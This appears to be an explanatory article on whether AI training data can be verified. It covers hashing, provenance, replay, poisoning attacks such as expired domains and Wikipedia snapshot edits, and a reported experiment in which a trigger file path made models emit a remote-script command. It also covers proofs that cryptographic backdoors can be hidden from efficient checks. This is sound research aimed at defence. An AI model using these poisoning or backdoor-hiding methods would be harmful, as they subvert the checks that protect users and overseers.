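# Can Training Data Be Fully Verified? Complexity Limits and Probabilistic Guarantees

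## What it means to verify training data

Verifying training data means checking a developer's claims about which texts an AI model was trained on, where they came from, whether any others were used, and whether someone planted harmful material among them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it collected from the public web. Almost nobody outside the developer sees that text. Buyers, copyright holders and regulators have to rely on the developer's account. Researchers have borrowed tools from cryptography, statistics and computer security to test it.

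Suppose a publisher wants a language model that wasn't trained on copyrighted text taken without permission. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, and two models trained on it, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T. To use one of these models, the publisher has to rely on the developers' claim that they trained it on this corpus and nothing else. Few developers are as open as these, who released the corpus, the filtered mixture, the code and intermediate versions of the models. Even so, no simple inspection of a model's seven billion parameters shows that they came from that text. In this field, the developer making a claim about training data is called the *prover*, and the publisher, or an auditor it hires, is called the *verifier*.

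A certificate would help only a little. Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* covers generative models built on licensed, open, public-domain or self-owned material. The certifier reviews a written submission and requires the developer to keep records of the data behind each model. Regulators are in much the same position. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce that duty since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the Office supervises these summaries "without performing a work-by-work assessment"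 and does not check whether particular content went into a model.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to provide a high-level summary of their training data covering twelve topics. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes early compliance as broad and vague at best. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), an illustrator may learn a dataset's source and collection dates from such a summary, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. The AI company xAI is challenging these limited requirements in a federal appeals court. In all of these arrangements, the main evidence is the developer's own statement.

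### From documents to weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training usually starts from random weights. In each update step, the training program takes a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens, and shifts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. For Comma v0.1-1T, each batch held 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. Training took 460,000 steps in the first stage and 18,000 more in a "cool-down" on the better sources. The two stages together used almost exactly one trillion tokens, which is the "1T" in the model's name.

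Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, a paper from Germany's federal office for information security, writes a step as a function T that takes the current weights and a batch and returns new weights. A run is then a chain:

f₁ = T(f₀, D₁), f₂ = T(f₁, D₂), …, fₖ = T(fₖ₋₁, Dₖ)

Here f₀ is the starting model, Dⱼ is the batch at step j, and fₖ is the final model. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) adds the optimizer state, which is the information about earlier updates that the program carries from step to step. When the program needs randomness, for the starting weights or the order of the documents, it uses a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the *random seed*. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved partway through training.

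Anyone who holds the data, their order, the seed and the settings can in principle repeat the whole training run and check whether it produces the released model. In practice, hardware noise means that no two runs return exactly the same final weights, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The released model is also not always the final checkpoint of a single run. Kandpal and colleagues averaged ten checkpoints from the cool-down to get each final Comma model. For the 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025), another fully open project, the developers ran the middle stage of training twice with different data orders and averaged the results.

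Data can change at every point along this path. The owner of a web page can rewrite it before the crawler arrives, or after a curator has reviewed it but before a trainer downloads it. Cleaning then changes the text deliberately. Kandpal and colleagues dropped non-English, badly scanned and toxic documents, replaced email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders, removed near-duplicates, and repeated favoured sources up to about six times in the one-trillion-token run. The result differed enough from the raw collection that they gave it a separate name, the Comma dataset. Someone can then edit the files in storage or as they cross networks, and the training program can load a batch that appears on no list. Later stages, such as fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, add their own data. Finally, someone with access can alter the weights directly, without using any data.

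### Four claims inside one word

People who ask for the "integrity" of training data usually want four things at once:

1. The *bytes claim*: the files are, bit for bit, the ones the developer described.
2. The *origin claim*: the files come from where the developer says they come from.
3. The *use claim*: the developer trained the model on these data and on no others.
4. The *harmlessness claim*: the files contain nothing that someone planted to corrupt the model.

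The standard way to check the bytes claim is with a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. If the function is secure, nobody can feasibly find two files that share a string. Deleting one comma from the Common Pile would produce a very different hash. Merkle trees extend the idea to single documents inside a large corpus. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) contains a real case, though it concerns model files rather than data. The documentation of the open model OLMo 2 1B names the training branch from which its developers took the final checkpoint, but the hashes of the main release and of that branch's last checkpoint do not match. The mismatch shows that the files differ, but not whether the reason is a wrong label, an extra processing step or something worse.

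A claim about training data must also specify which bytes it covers. A publisher who hashes the raw Common Pile and compares the result with hashes of the files used to train Comma will find a harmless mismatch, because cleaning changed the data.

A hash cannot detect a false claim about where data came from. A pirated novel with a false licence label can be hashed in the same way as a genuine public-domain one. Kandpal and colleagues describe "license laundering", in which someone without the rights to a work redistributes it under an open licence. They left out several well-known sources because of this risk, checked the thousand largest web domains in their crawl by hand, and still warn that unsuitable material may have got through.

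The use claim has two halves, and "no others" is the harder one to verify. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents language models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918, along with a public ledger that identifies each document in the corpus and lists of what the developers excluded. The ledger documents the corpus well, but it would look the same if a modern encyclopedia article had slipped into the training run, because it describes the files and not what the training program did with them. According to *SciCheck* (2026), most integrity tools for machine learning likewise validate the data but not the training process. "No others" also needs a defined scope. The filters that decided which documents stayed in the Comma dataset had themselves learned from other data, including a public collection of toxic comments. Those comments shaped the corpus, but the model did not train on them,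 so a sensible use claim does not cover them.

The harmlessness claim covers only deliberate corruption, not other flaws one might find in a corpus, such as bias or bad taste. A *poisoned document* is a training example planted to change the model's behaviour. Often the aim is a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets some condition, the *trigger*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), reported an experiment by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic, who trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. The poisoned documents were ordinary-looking texts with hidden instructions, such as commit messages, which are programmers' notes on code changes. The trigger was a file path containing the string "anthropic", and the backdoor was to answer with a command that runs a remote script.

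With 0.1% of the pre-training text poisoned, the largest model produced the attacker's command in 92.7% of the trigger tests. A test counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the command, so this figure overstates how often a single attempt would succeed. More troubling for a verifier, the backdoor activated on 0.0% of ordinary requests, so routine testing would not have detected it, and later training on entirely clean data did not remove it.

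Proof of one claim about training data can be mistaken for proof of another. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane propose signing and hashing every dataset, program and model in the pipeline. They write that once the hashes authenticate all of these, "the system's integrity is assured". This is right for the bytes claim, and their records of where each component came from support the origin claim. It does not hold for harmlessness, because a document poisoned before anyone hashed it passes every later comparison. Berghoff is more careful. His method shows that the data provided were the data used, and he states that it leaves open whether those data are free of manipulation.

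### Three adversaries

Who might make a claim about training data false matters as much as the claim itself. An *outsider* has no access to the developer's systems but can plant material where a crawler will find it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) describes two reliable ways to do this. The first exploits datasets that are only lists of web addresses, from which each trainer downloads the content afresh. When a listed domain expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different content. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. The second exploits snapshots, such as those of Wikipedia. Its official copying procedure visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before an article is copied. Volunteers revert vandalism within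 minutes on average, but the snapshot keeps the bad version.

An outsider always threatens the harmlessness claim. The expired-domain trick also breaks the bytes claim, since trainers receive something other than what the curator saw, and it undermines the origin claim, since the address is right but the domain has a different owner. Hashes recorded when the curator built the list would catch the swap, but they would also reject images that somebody had innocently resized or re-encoded. Hashes don't help against the Wikipedia edit. The text did come from Wikipedia and nobody altered it afterwards, so the origin and bytes claims are true even though the document is poisoned. The use claim remains true under both attacks, because the developer trained on exactly the files it had.

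Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset when they wrote, but people are now at least trying. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community with 46,000 followers devoted to feeding false text to AI scrapers. Its best-known success was a false report in an AI search summary that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This is weak evidence that the group has affected training, because the search tool may have quoted a live page.

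An *insider* can write to the corpus or change its files in transit over the network. Stokes and colleagues consider this attacker, as well as one who tampers with the training software but not the data. An insider who edits the corpus directly threatens the bytes claim and the harmlessness claim. The use claim then fails by accident, because an honest developer names corpus A but has trained on a doctored copy. A hash exposes the edit only if it was computed beforehand, since a later hash would certify the doctored version.

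The third adversary is the *dishonest developer*, who lies about the training run itself. Choi and colleagues focus on a developer who trains on one dataset, perhaps one that breaks a law or a contract, and shows the verifier another. Liu and Sharma worry about researchers who train on a test's questions and then report a high score on it. The use claim is the most natural one to falsify, but a dishonest developer can falsify any of the claims because they keep the records and run the machines. They can misstate a source, give the auditor a cleaned-up copy of the files, or plant a backdoor. Choi and colleagues assume that such a developer lies only when confident of escaping detection. If so, a check that catches most lies may be enough to deter them, provided that getting caught carries a penalty.

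### How a check can go wrong

A check can fail in two ways. It raises a *false alarm* when it rejects an honest prover. For example, a verifier who reruns part of the training and requires identical weights will reject honest developers because of hardware noise. A check can also pass when the fault it looks for is present, and the chance of this is the *miss probability*. Choi and colleagues limit both errors in their definition of a valid protocol. The verifier must accept an honest prover with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and must, with probability at least 1 − δ₂, reject any false dataset that an adversary could feasibly construct, where δ₁ and δ₂ are both well below one half.

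Read literally, the second condition covers a false dataset that differs from the true one in a single document. Choi and colleagues concede that a check much cheaper than the original training will almost certainly miss a difference of only a few data points, and they aim at substantial ones. A miss probability therefore means little until one adds the *tolerance*, the smallest number of bad documents or altered training steps that the check is designed to detect. Berghoff's formula for spot checks makes the dependence plain. Divide a run into m segments, let the developer falsify a of them, and let the verifier recompute v chosen at random. Each draw misses with probability of about 1 − a/m, so all of them miss with probability of about

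p ≈ (1 − a/m)ᵛ

If a verifier recomputes 50 of 2,500 segments, a developer who falsified five of them escapes detection about 90% of the time, while one who falsified 100 escapes about 13% of the time.

The tolerance a verifier needs depends on the claim. In a dispute over whether a developer used a large pirated library, a tolerance of 1% of the corpus may be fine. But fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model, according to Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, and a 1% tolerance would leave nearly 3,000 documents unverified in a corpus the size of the one behind *Wieszcz-XIX*, which has 294,369.

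Which of the four claims can a verifier check completely, and what resources does that require? Where a complete check is impractical or none is known, how small can the verifier make the miss probability, for what tolerance, against which adversary and under what assumptions?

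## Which complete checks are merely costly and which do not exist

A complete check catches a single altered document or training step with near certainty. For the bytes claim, such a check takes little computing time. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, at four bytes per token, is 60 terabytes. One processor core hashing a gigabyte per second would finish in about 17 hours, and a hundred cores would finish in ten minutes. The verifier then compares the result with a hash made when the files were still correct.

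No computation on the data can completely check the origin claim, however powerful the computer. A pirated copy can be identical to a legitimate one, so any program, including a hash function, returns the same answer for both. The verifier needs evidence from outside the files, such as the author's digital signature or a trusted record of the download, and that evidence is only as trustworthy as the person who made it. Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*, start from a similar limit, which is that a client with no access to a data source cannot verify an analysis firm's claims about it.

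Checking the use claim completely takes a lot of computation, but the method is straightforward. The verifier replays every step from the developer's training record (the saved data order, seed, settings and checkpoints). If the replay starts from freshly generated random weights and arrives at the released model, no other data could have entered the training, except data whose effect fits within the margin the verifier allows for hardware noise. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an inspection regime for governments based on this idea. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory, and inspectors would check that retraining from the developer's record leads to the saved weights. To rule out secret runs, inspectors would also have to account for all the specialised chips the developer owns. The scheme does not cover small runs, such as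 fine-tuning on consumer hardware.

A full replay takes about as much computation as the original training. By the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, training a model the size of Comma v0.1-1T takes about 4 × 10²² operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need around 29,000 hours, while one processor core can hash the same trillion tokens in little more than an hour. Replay still counts as tractable in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A problem is tractable if the computation it requires grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size (*polynomial time*), and the computation for replay grows in proportion to the number of training steps.

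Neither a perfect replay nor a cryptographic proof that the computation ran as promised can settle the harmlessness claim. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* that such a proof cannot reveal skewed training data. People who call verifying training data intractable usually mean verifying harmlessness, and they give several different arguments for this view.

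### Unread documents and harmful combinations

If two corpora differ only in one document, which is harmless in the first and poisoned in the second, a verifier who never reads that document and has no other information about it must give the same verdict on both. Someone who reads a random 99% of the corpus will therefore miss a lone poisoned document 1% of the time. A better algorithm cannot lower that rate, because when the document goes unread, the verifier has read the same text in both cases.

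This is a good argument for reading everything, which a computer can do. If a program could recognise every poisoned document on sight, it would need to examine each document in the corpus only once, and the computing time would again grow in proportion to the corpus. The weakness is that the program may misclassify documents. A human reviewer might judge better, but at 300 tokens a minute without a break, one person would take about 95,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens.

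It gets harder if documents do damage only in combination, so that each looks innocent alone. Suppose an attack takes 250 documents, in line with Anand's figure of fewer than 300. The number of ways to choose 250 documents from a billion is

C(10⁹, 250) ≈ (10⁹)²⁵⁰ / 250! ≈ 10²²⁵⁰ / 10⁴⁹³ ≈ 10¹⁷⁵⁷

A billion documents can form about 10¹⁷⁵⁷ groups of 250, more than any computer will ever try. That count alone doesn't prove that finding the most harmful group is impossible. A huge number of combinations makes a problem hard only if it has no structure that lets the verifier rule out most of them together. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, but anyone can sort one in a few minutes because sorting doesn't involve trying the orders one by one. Similarly, if a group's harm were simply the sum of a score for each document, the verifier could find the most harmful group by computing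 a billion scores and taking the 250 highest.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes, for example, a developer who gives each of N training examples a score. The scores are supposed to predict how a model trained on any subset of the examples would behave on a chosen test. There are 2ᴺ subsets, and computing good scores can take many training runs. One earlier project trained three million small image models to do it. A developer who pays data suppliers according to their scores might cheat by halving every score. A verifier can confirm that the scores are within ε of the best possible (in average squared error) by handing part of the work to the developer and spot-checking the answers. The number of retrainings this takes grows only as 1/ε² and does not depend on N.

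This doesn't solve the poisoning problem, because the guarantee is an average over random subsets. If 250 documents affect the model only when all of them are present, a random half of the corpus contains the whole group with probability 2⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁵, so the group has practically no effect on the average. The verifier would also have to choose a test that contains the trigger, which it doesn't know.

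### Planted patterns and natural ones

The checks so far assume that the verifier knows what counts as poison. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody knows this without further assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and kept the label "cat". A model trained on the result leaned towards "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else. The hats worked as a backdoor, yet a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label. They also showed that models trained on unmodified ImageNet react so strongly to tennis balls that adding a small one to another picture can change the answer to "tennis ball". It is hard to say why a detector should flag the hats but ignore the tennis balls, and Khaddaj and colleagues call the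 task of detecting backdoors ill-defined without further assumptions.

 

Better detectors would not settle this, because the same picture of a cat in a hat could be a family snapshot or part of an attack. To that extent, the harmlessness claim is hard to verify for the same reason as the origin claim, which is that the deciding fact is not in the files. A verifier can avoid this problem by ignoring intent and testing only whether the data give the model some specified bad behaviour. For a language model that is often the better test, because a model that answers with a command to run a remote script is dangerous whether or not anyone planned it. But the verifier then has to list the behaviours in advance, and will also flag natural flaws.

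Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a formal version of the argument. In their model, a training set consists of N independent samples. Either all of them come from a clean distribution P₀, or a fixed fraction comes from a poisoned distribution P_b. The detector receives the whole training set and even knows P₀ exactly, but it doesn't know P_b. If there are infinitely many possible samples, then for every detector there is some pair of distributions on which it does no better than a coin toss, even when the two overlap only slightly. If the number of possible samples is finite but very large, a detector with an error probability of at most α needs roughly

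N ≥ √(β |X| ln(1/2α))

training samples, where |X| is the number of possible samples and β is the overlap that the detector must cope with. Take texts of just ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 10⁴⁷ of them. With β = 0.1, a detector that errs at most a quarter of the time would need about 8 × 10²² training texts.

This theorem rules out a single detector that works for every clean source and every attack, but it does not describe an attack that defeats every detector. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can succeed in specific scenarios, and a detector that also knows P_b can use a standard statistical test. A working detector therefore has to assume something about the data or the attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues find such assumptions in all the existing defences they examine. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the trained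 network, and others assume that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples reduce accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

### The hardness of exact detection

Khaddaj and colleagues then make an assumption of their own: the trigger is the strongest *feature* in the data. A feature is any pattern that an example either has or lacks, and its strength is the amount by which one more training example with the pattern changes the model's output on other examples that have it. To measure this, they train many models on random subsets and estimate a table W of how much each training example influences the output on every other. Finding the poison becomes an optimisation problem:

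maximise vᵀ M v, where v has n entries, exactly p of them 1 and the rest 0

Here n is the number of training examples, p is the number of poisoned ones, and M is the table W with a correction along its diagonal. Each 1 in v marks a suspect, so the formula adds up the suspects' influence on one another. If the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin and the estimates in W are accurate enough, the best v marks exactly the poisoned examples. Because the score depends on pairs, the verifier can no longer rank the examples one at a time.

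Khaddaj and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this problem is *NP-hard* in general. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) describes guaranteed detection of this kind as *NP-complete*. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems in which anyone can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Here the question would be whether some group of p examples scores above a given threshold, and the group itself is the evidence. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast algorithm for one of them would give fast algorithms for all, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

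But NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If this belief is right, no fast algorithm solves the problem for every possible table M, including tables designed to be difficult, but one might still work on the tables that come from real training data. When Khaddaj and colleagues gave a simplified version of their problem to a commercial solver, each instance took several days. They switched to a simple search that starts from a random group of suspects and keeps making the swap that most improves the score. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the suspicion scores from this search ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one between 74% and 96% of the time. In one of these tests, they removed the most suspicious 10% of the images and retrained the model. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 20% to 85%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less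 than two percentage points.

The search that produced these results was not guaranteed to find the best group. The results also required training 100,000 models for each attack, so for a large language model, the compute needed to build the table W would rule out the method long before NP-hardness became a problem. An attacker can also look for difficult cases, so good performance on typical data is less reassuring here than in settings without an adversary.

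The hardness of one formulation also does not carry over to every other. Esfandiari and colleagues give a polynomial-time test that detects any effective trigger attack with a probability better than guessing. They assume that the source was once clean and that the order of the examples carries no information. Their definition covers data labelled with a fixed set of categories, and attacks that alter existing examples. The guarantee therefore does not extend to the most obvious threat to a language model, which is an outsider who adds examples by publishing web pages for a crawler to collect.

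Membership in NP helps someone prove that a corpus is poisoned, because showing one guilty group is enough. To prove that the corpus is clean, the developer must show that no such group exists, and no known method gives short, easily checked proofs of this for every corpus. By a classic theorem about interactive proofs, a long exchange of questions and answers can do it in principle, but the honest prover may need an impractical amount of computation.

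### When checking needs less data than finding out

Interactive proofs have been more useful for a different question, which is how much data a verifier needs. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a developer who offers a classifier and claims that it is nearly the best in some family of classifiers for an unknown source of labelled examples. The verifier can draw its own examples from the source and question the developer. It wants to accept only if

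L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

where L(h) is the error rate of the classifier h on the source and L(H) is the lowest error rate in the family H. The size of the family enters through its *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way.

If the family contains a perfect classifier, checking is easy. The verifier tests h on fresh examples and counts the mistakes, and the number of examples it needs does not depend on d. Without that promise, the verifier also has to know how well the best classifier would do, because an error rate of 15% could be excellent or terrible. For some families, the developer can supply a certificate that no member has an error rate below a certain level. Goldwasser and colleagues show this for classifiers made of d simple cut-off rules, when h is allowed an error rate of up to twice the lowest in the family plus ε. They also construct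 a family for which the developer's help saves almost nothing.

Mutreja and Shafer (2023) prove in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that when a perfect classifier is not guaranteed to exist, the saving is at most quadratic in d. If learning takes on the order of a million examples because of the size of the family, checking takes at least on the order of a thousand. They achieve this square-root dependence on d for classifiers that answer "yes" on a union of d intervals.

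*Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) studies claims about the source itself, such as how many distinct items it contains or how evenly it spreads over them. For a source with up to N possible items, a prover's help again reduces the number of draws roughly quadratically. The birthday paradox limits this reduction, because a verifier cannot say anything about the claim until it has seen some item twice, which takes about √N draws. Verifying that a source is *close* to even takes at least about √N draws, but one draw can suffice to verify that it is *far* from even. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send the prover an item from the source or from an even distribution, then asks which it was.

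The table gives the main bounds, without constants and logarithmic factors except where shown.

| Claim to check | Samples to find out alone | Samples to verify with a prover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier has low error, and a perfect one exists | at least d/ε | 1/ε² | Goldwasser and colleagues |
| Classifier is near-best among d cut-off rules | d | √d | Goldwasser and colleagues |
| Classifier is near-best in a specially built family | d | d | Goldwasser and colleagues |
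| Classifier is near-best in any family | d/ε² | at least √d/ε² | Mutreja and Shafer |
| Entropy or number of distinct items in a source | N/log N | √N | Herman and Rothblum |

Herman and Rothblum (2025) extend the saving to any property that a computer can efficiently judge from a full description of the source. They assume that secure hash functions exist and that a cheating prover would have limited computing power. The verifier needs about √N/ρ² samples, where ρ is the gap between sources it should accept and sources it should reject. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) gets below √N for properties that do not depend on the names of the items. Its verifier can restrict the source to two items of its choice and see which comes up more often, and the number of such queries grows only with a power of log N.

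None of these results helps find a few poisoned documents. In a source of a billion equally likely documents, 250 poisoned ones make up a share of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. With a gap ρ that small, √N/ρ² is about 5 × 10¹⁷ samples, far more work than reading all billion documents. By the same formula, sampling saves effort only when the gap exceeds about 0.6%, or nearly six million documents. The classifier results have a similar limitation. A backdoor whose trigger almost never occurs in the source adds almost nothing to the error rate, so a backdoored model can truly be near-best and pass the check.

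### Four meanings of "intractable"

"Intractable" can simply mean too expensive. Replaying all of training is intractable in this sense for a small auditor, and so is human review of a web-sized corpus. Cheaper hardware helps, and so does checking less and accepting a small probability of missing something.

A problem can also be *hard in the worst case*, as the exact search for the strongest feature is. More money does not remove this hardness, but real cases may be much easier than the worst one, and an approximate answer may be enough.

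A problem that is *hard under cryptographic assumptions* has no such workaround. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve these problems even for randomly generated cases, so anyone can produce hard cases on purpose. Verifiers rely on this hardness whenever they trust a hash, and attackers may be able to use it to hide a backdoor from every efficient test.

Finally, a question may not be *well defined*. No amount of computing can settle whether an image of a cat in a hat is poison until the verifier defines what counts as poison or finds out who added the hat.

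## Can poison be hidden from every efficient check?

An attacker who controls the training of certain simple models can hide a backdoor from every efficient test, if some well-studied problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proven methods tamper with the model itself or with the random numbers used in training. They don't use poisoned documents, and an attacker who can only plant documents has less freedom.

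A test counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time. Suppose a test T examines a model and answers 1 when it suspects a backdoor. Let h be a model from honest training and h̃ a backdoored one. The backdoor is *undetectable* if, for every efficient T, the difference

|Pr[T(h̃) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the problem's size. Pr[T(h) = 1] is the false-alarm rate and Pr[T(h̃) = 1] is one minus the miss probability, so the two error rates add up to almost exactly 1. A test that wrongly accuses 1% of honest models will miss about 99% of the backdoored ones. The verifier could do as well by accusing 1% of all models at random.

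### A backdoor behind a digital signature

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave formal definitions of this kind and proved that such backdoors exist under standard assumptions. Their running example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any rejected application approved by changing a few of the last digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

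In the *black-box* setting, the bank can only submit applications and read the answers. The firm builds its backdoor from a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. It adds a small routine to the classifier. The routine treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a signature, and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature, and the bank would have to forge one to find an application that does. At the common 128-bit security level, that takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 10²² years at a billion attempts per second.

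The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Almost all of cryptography depends on that assumption. Seeing many altered applications doesn't help anyone make a new one. The firm can also restructure the network so that further training doesn't change it.

But anyone who can read the model's code or weights can see the signature routine. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it there. A full replay would also expose it, because the bank's data are all clean and honest training on them would not produce such a routine.

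### A backdoor in the random numbers

In the *white-box* setting, the bank receives every weight of the model and all the training data, and still cannot find the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for a method called random Fourier features, which produces classifiers of the form

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The training program draws the vectors gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the weights wᵢ from the data. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which flips its sign. This reverses the sign of the sum and therefore the decision.

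The secret vector can also be very sparse, so the attack needs to change only about d^ε of an input's d entries, where ε can be any positive number. With a million entries and ε = 1/4, that is about 32 entries, ignoring constants.

To anyone without k, the vectors gᵢ look like random draws from a normal distribution. Telling the two apart is a problem called continuous learning with errors. An efficient solution would yield an efficient way to find unusually short vectors in any *lattice* (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), and cryptographers believe no such method exists. A second version of the backdoor, for neural networks with the more common ReLU units, relies on the difficulty of finding a tightly connected group hidden in a large random network. Both versions have a weakness that the signature backdoor lacks. In the Fourier version, anyone who sees one altered input and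 its original can subtract them to get k, and then alter any other input.

The trainer in this attack runs the prescribed program on the prescribed data, so all four claims about the data are true. Every hash matches, and a reviewer who reads every document finds nothing wrong. Even a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly will pass if it doesn't cover how the random numbers were chosen. To prevent the attack, the verifier has to control where those numbers come from, for example by supplying them itself or by making the developer commit to a random seed in a way that prevents it from picking a convenient one.

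It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The networks in the proofs have a single hidden layer and a random part that training does not change, whereas language models have many layers and training adjusts nearly all of their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive such training.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that the Fourier backdoor gives its owner little advantage, because an efficient attacker without the key can find changes to the input that do at least as much damage. The paper constructs a stronger backdoor for networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The trainer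 draws the first layer in a special way and keeps a secret vector z. For any input x, the network then gives almost the same output on x + z as on x. Such a pair could get a dangerous file past a scanner that judges files by their similarity to known ones.

This backdoor is hidden even from a verifier with unlimited computing power. The probability distributions of honest and backdoored models differ by only about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, and no test can distinguish them by more than that. An honest model of this type also has pairs of different inputs with nearly equal outputs. The trainer's advantage is knowing one such pair, which nobody else could find efficiently if standard assumptions about lattices hold. So even a verifier who found a pair could not conclude that anyone had planted it. Here too, the trainer changes only the random numbers for the first layer, not the training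 data or the update steps.

### Catching the trigger in use

A verifier who has only the model must search for a trigger among all possible inputs. Someone who monitors the model in use has an easier task, because the attacker eventually has to enter the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an honest function f from some family of yes-or-no functions.
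2. A random draw from the source determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same family. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random draw in step 2 is essential, since an attacker who could choose the trigger freely would find it too easy to hide.

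With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is 1 − Θ(dε), or one half if that is larger. Here d is the family's VC dimension, and Θ hides a constant. The defender evaluates the suspect function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and learns a fresh function from the results. A sample this small will probably contain no input on which f and f* disagree, so the fresh function tends to give the honest answer at x*. The defender repeats this with new samples, and if most of the fresh functions disagree with the suspect one on an input, that input is probably a trigger.

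A rare trigger helps the defender here, although it defeats a verifier who tests random inputs. In the proof sketch, the defender fails with probability about 15dε, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender fails about 1.5% of the time. But a neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights. If d were seven billion, the defender would be guaranteed to do better than chance only against backdoors that affect fewer than about one input in 200 billion.

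If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the family from examples, the defender can also be efficient. Defence can also be easier than learning. For small decision trees and evenly distributed inputs, the defender only has to check whether the input follows an unusually long path through the tree. However, Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defence works for all circuits of polynomial size, if one-way functions exist and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, is possible. The attacker takes a function whose answers look random, changes its answer at x*, and scrambles the resulting program. Even when given x*, the defender can barely do better than guessing.

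### Why poisoned labels can't hide a cryptographic rule

The attacker in this game writes the function directly. An outsider who plants web pages can only supply examples and rely on the developer's training program to turn them into a backdoor. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), this restriction rules out hiding a trigger rule behind cryptography.

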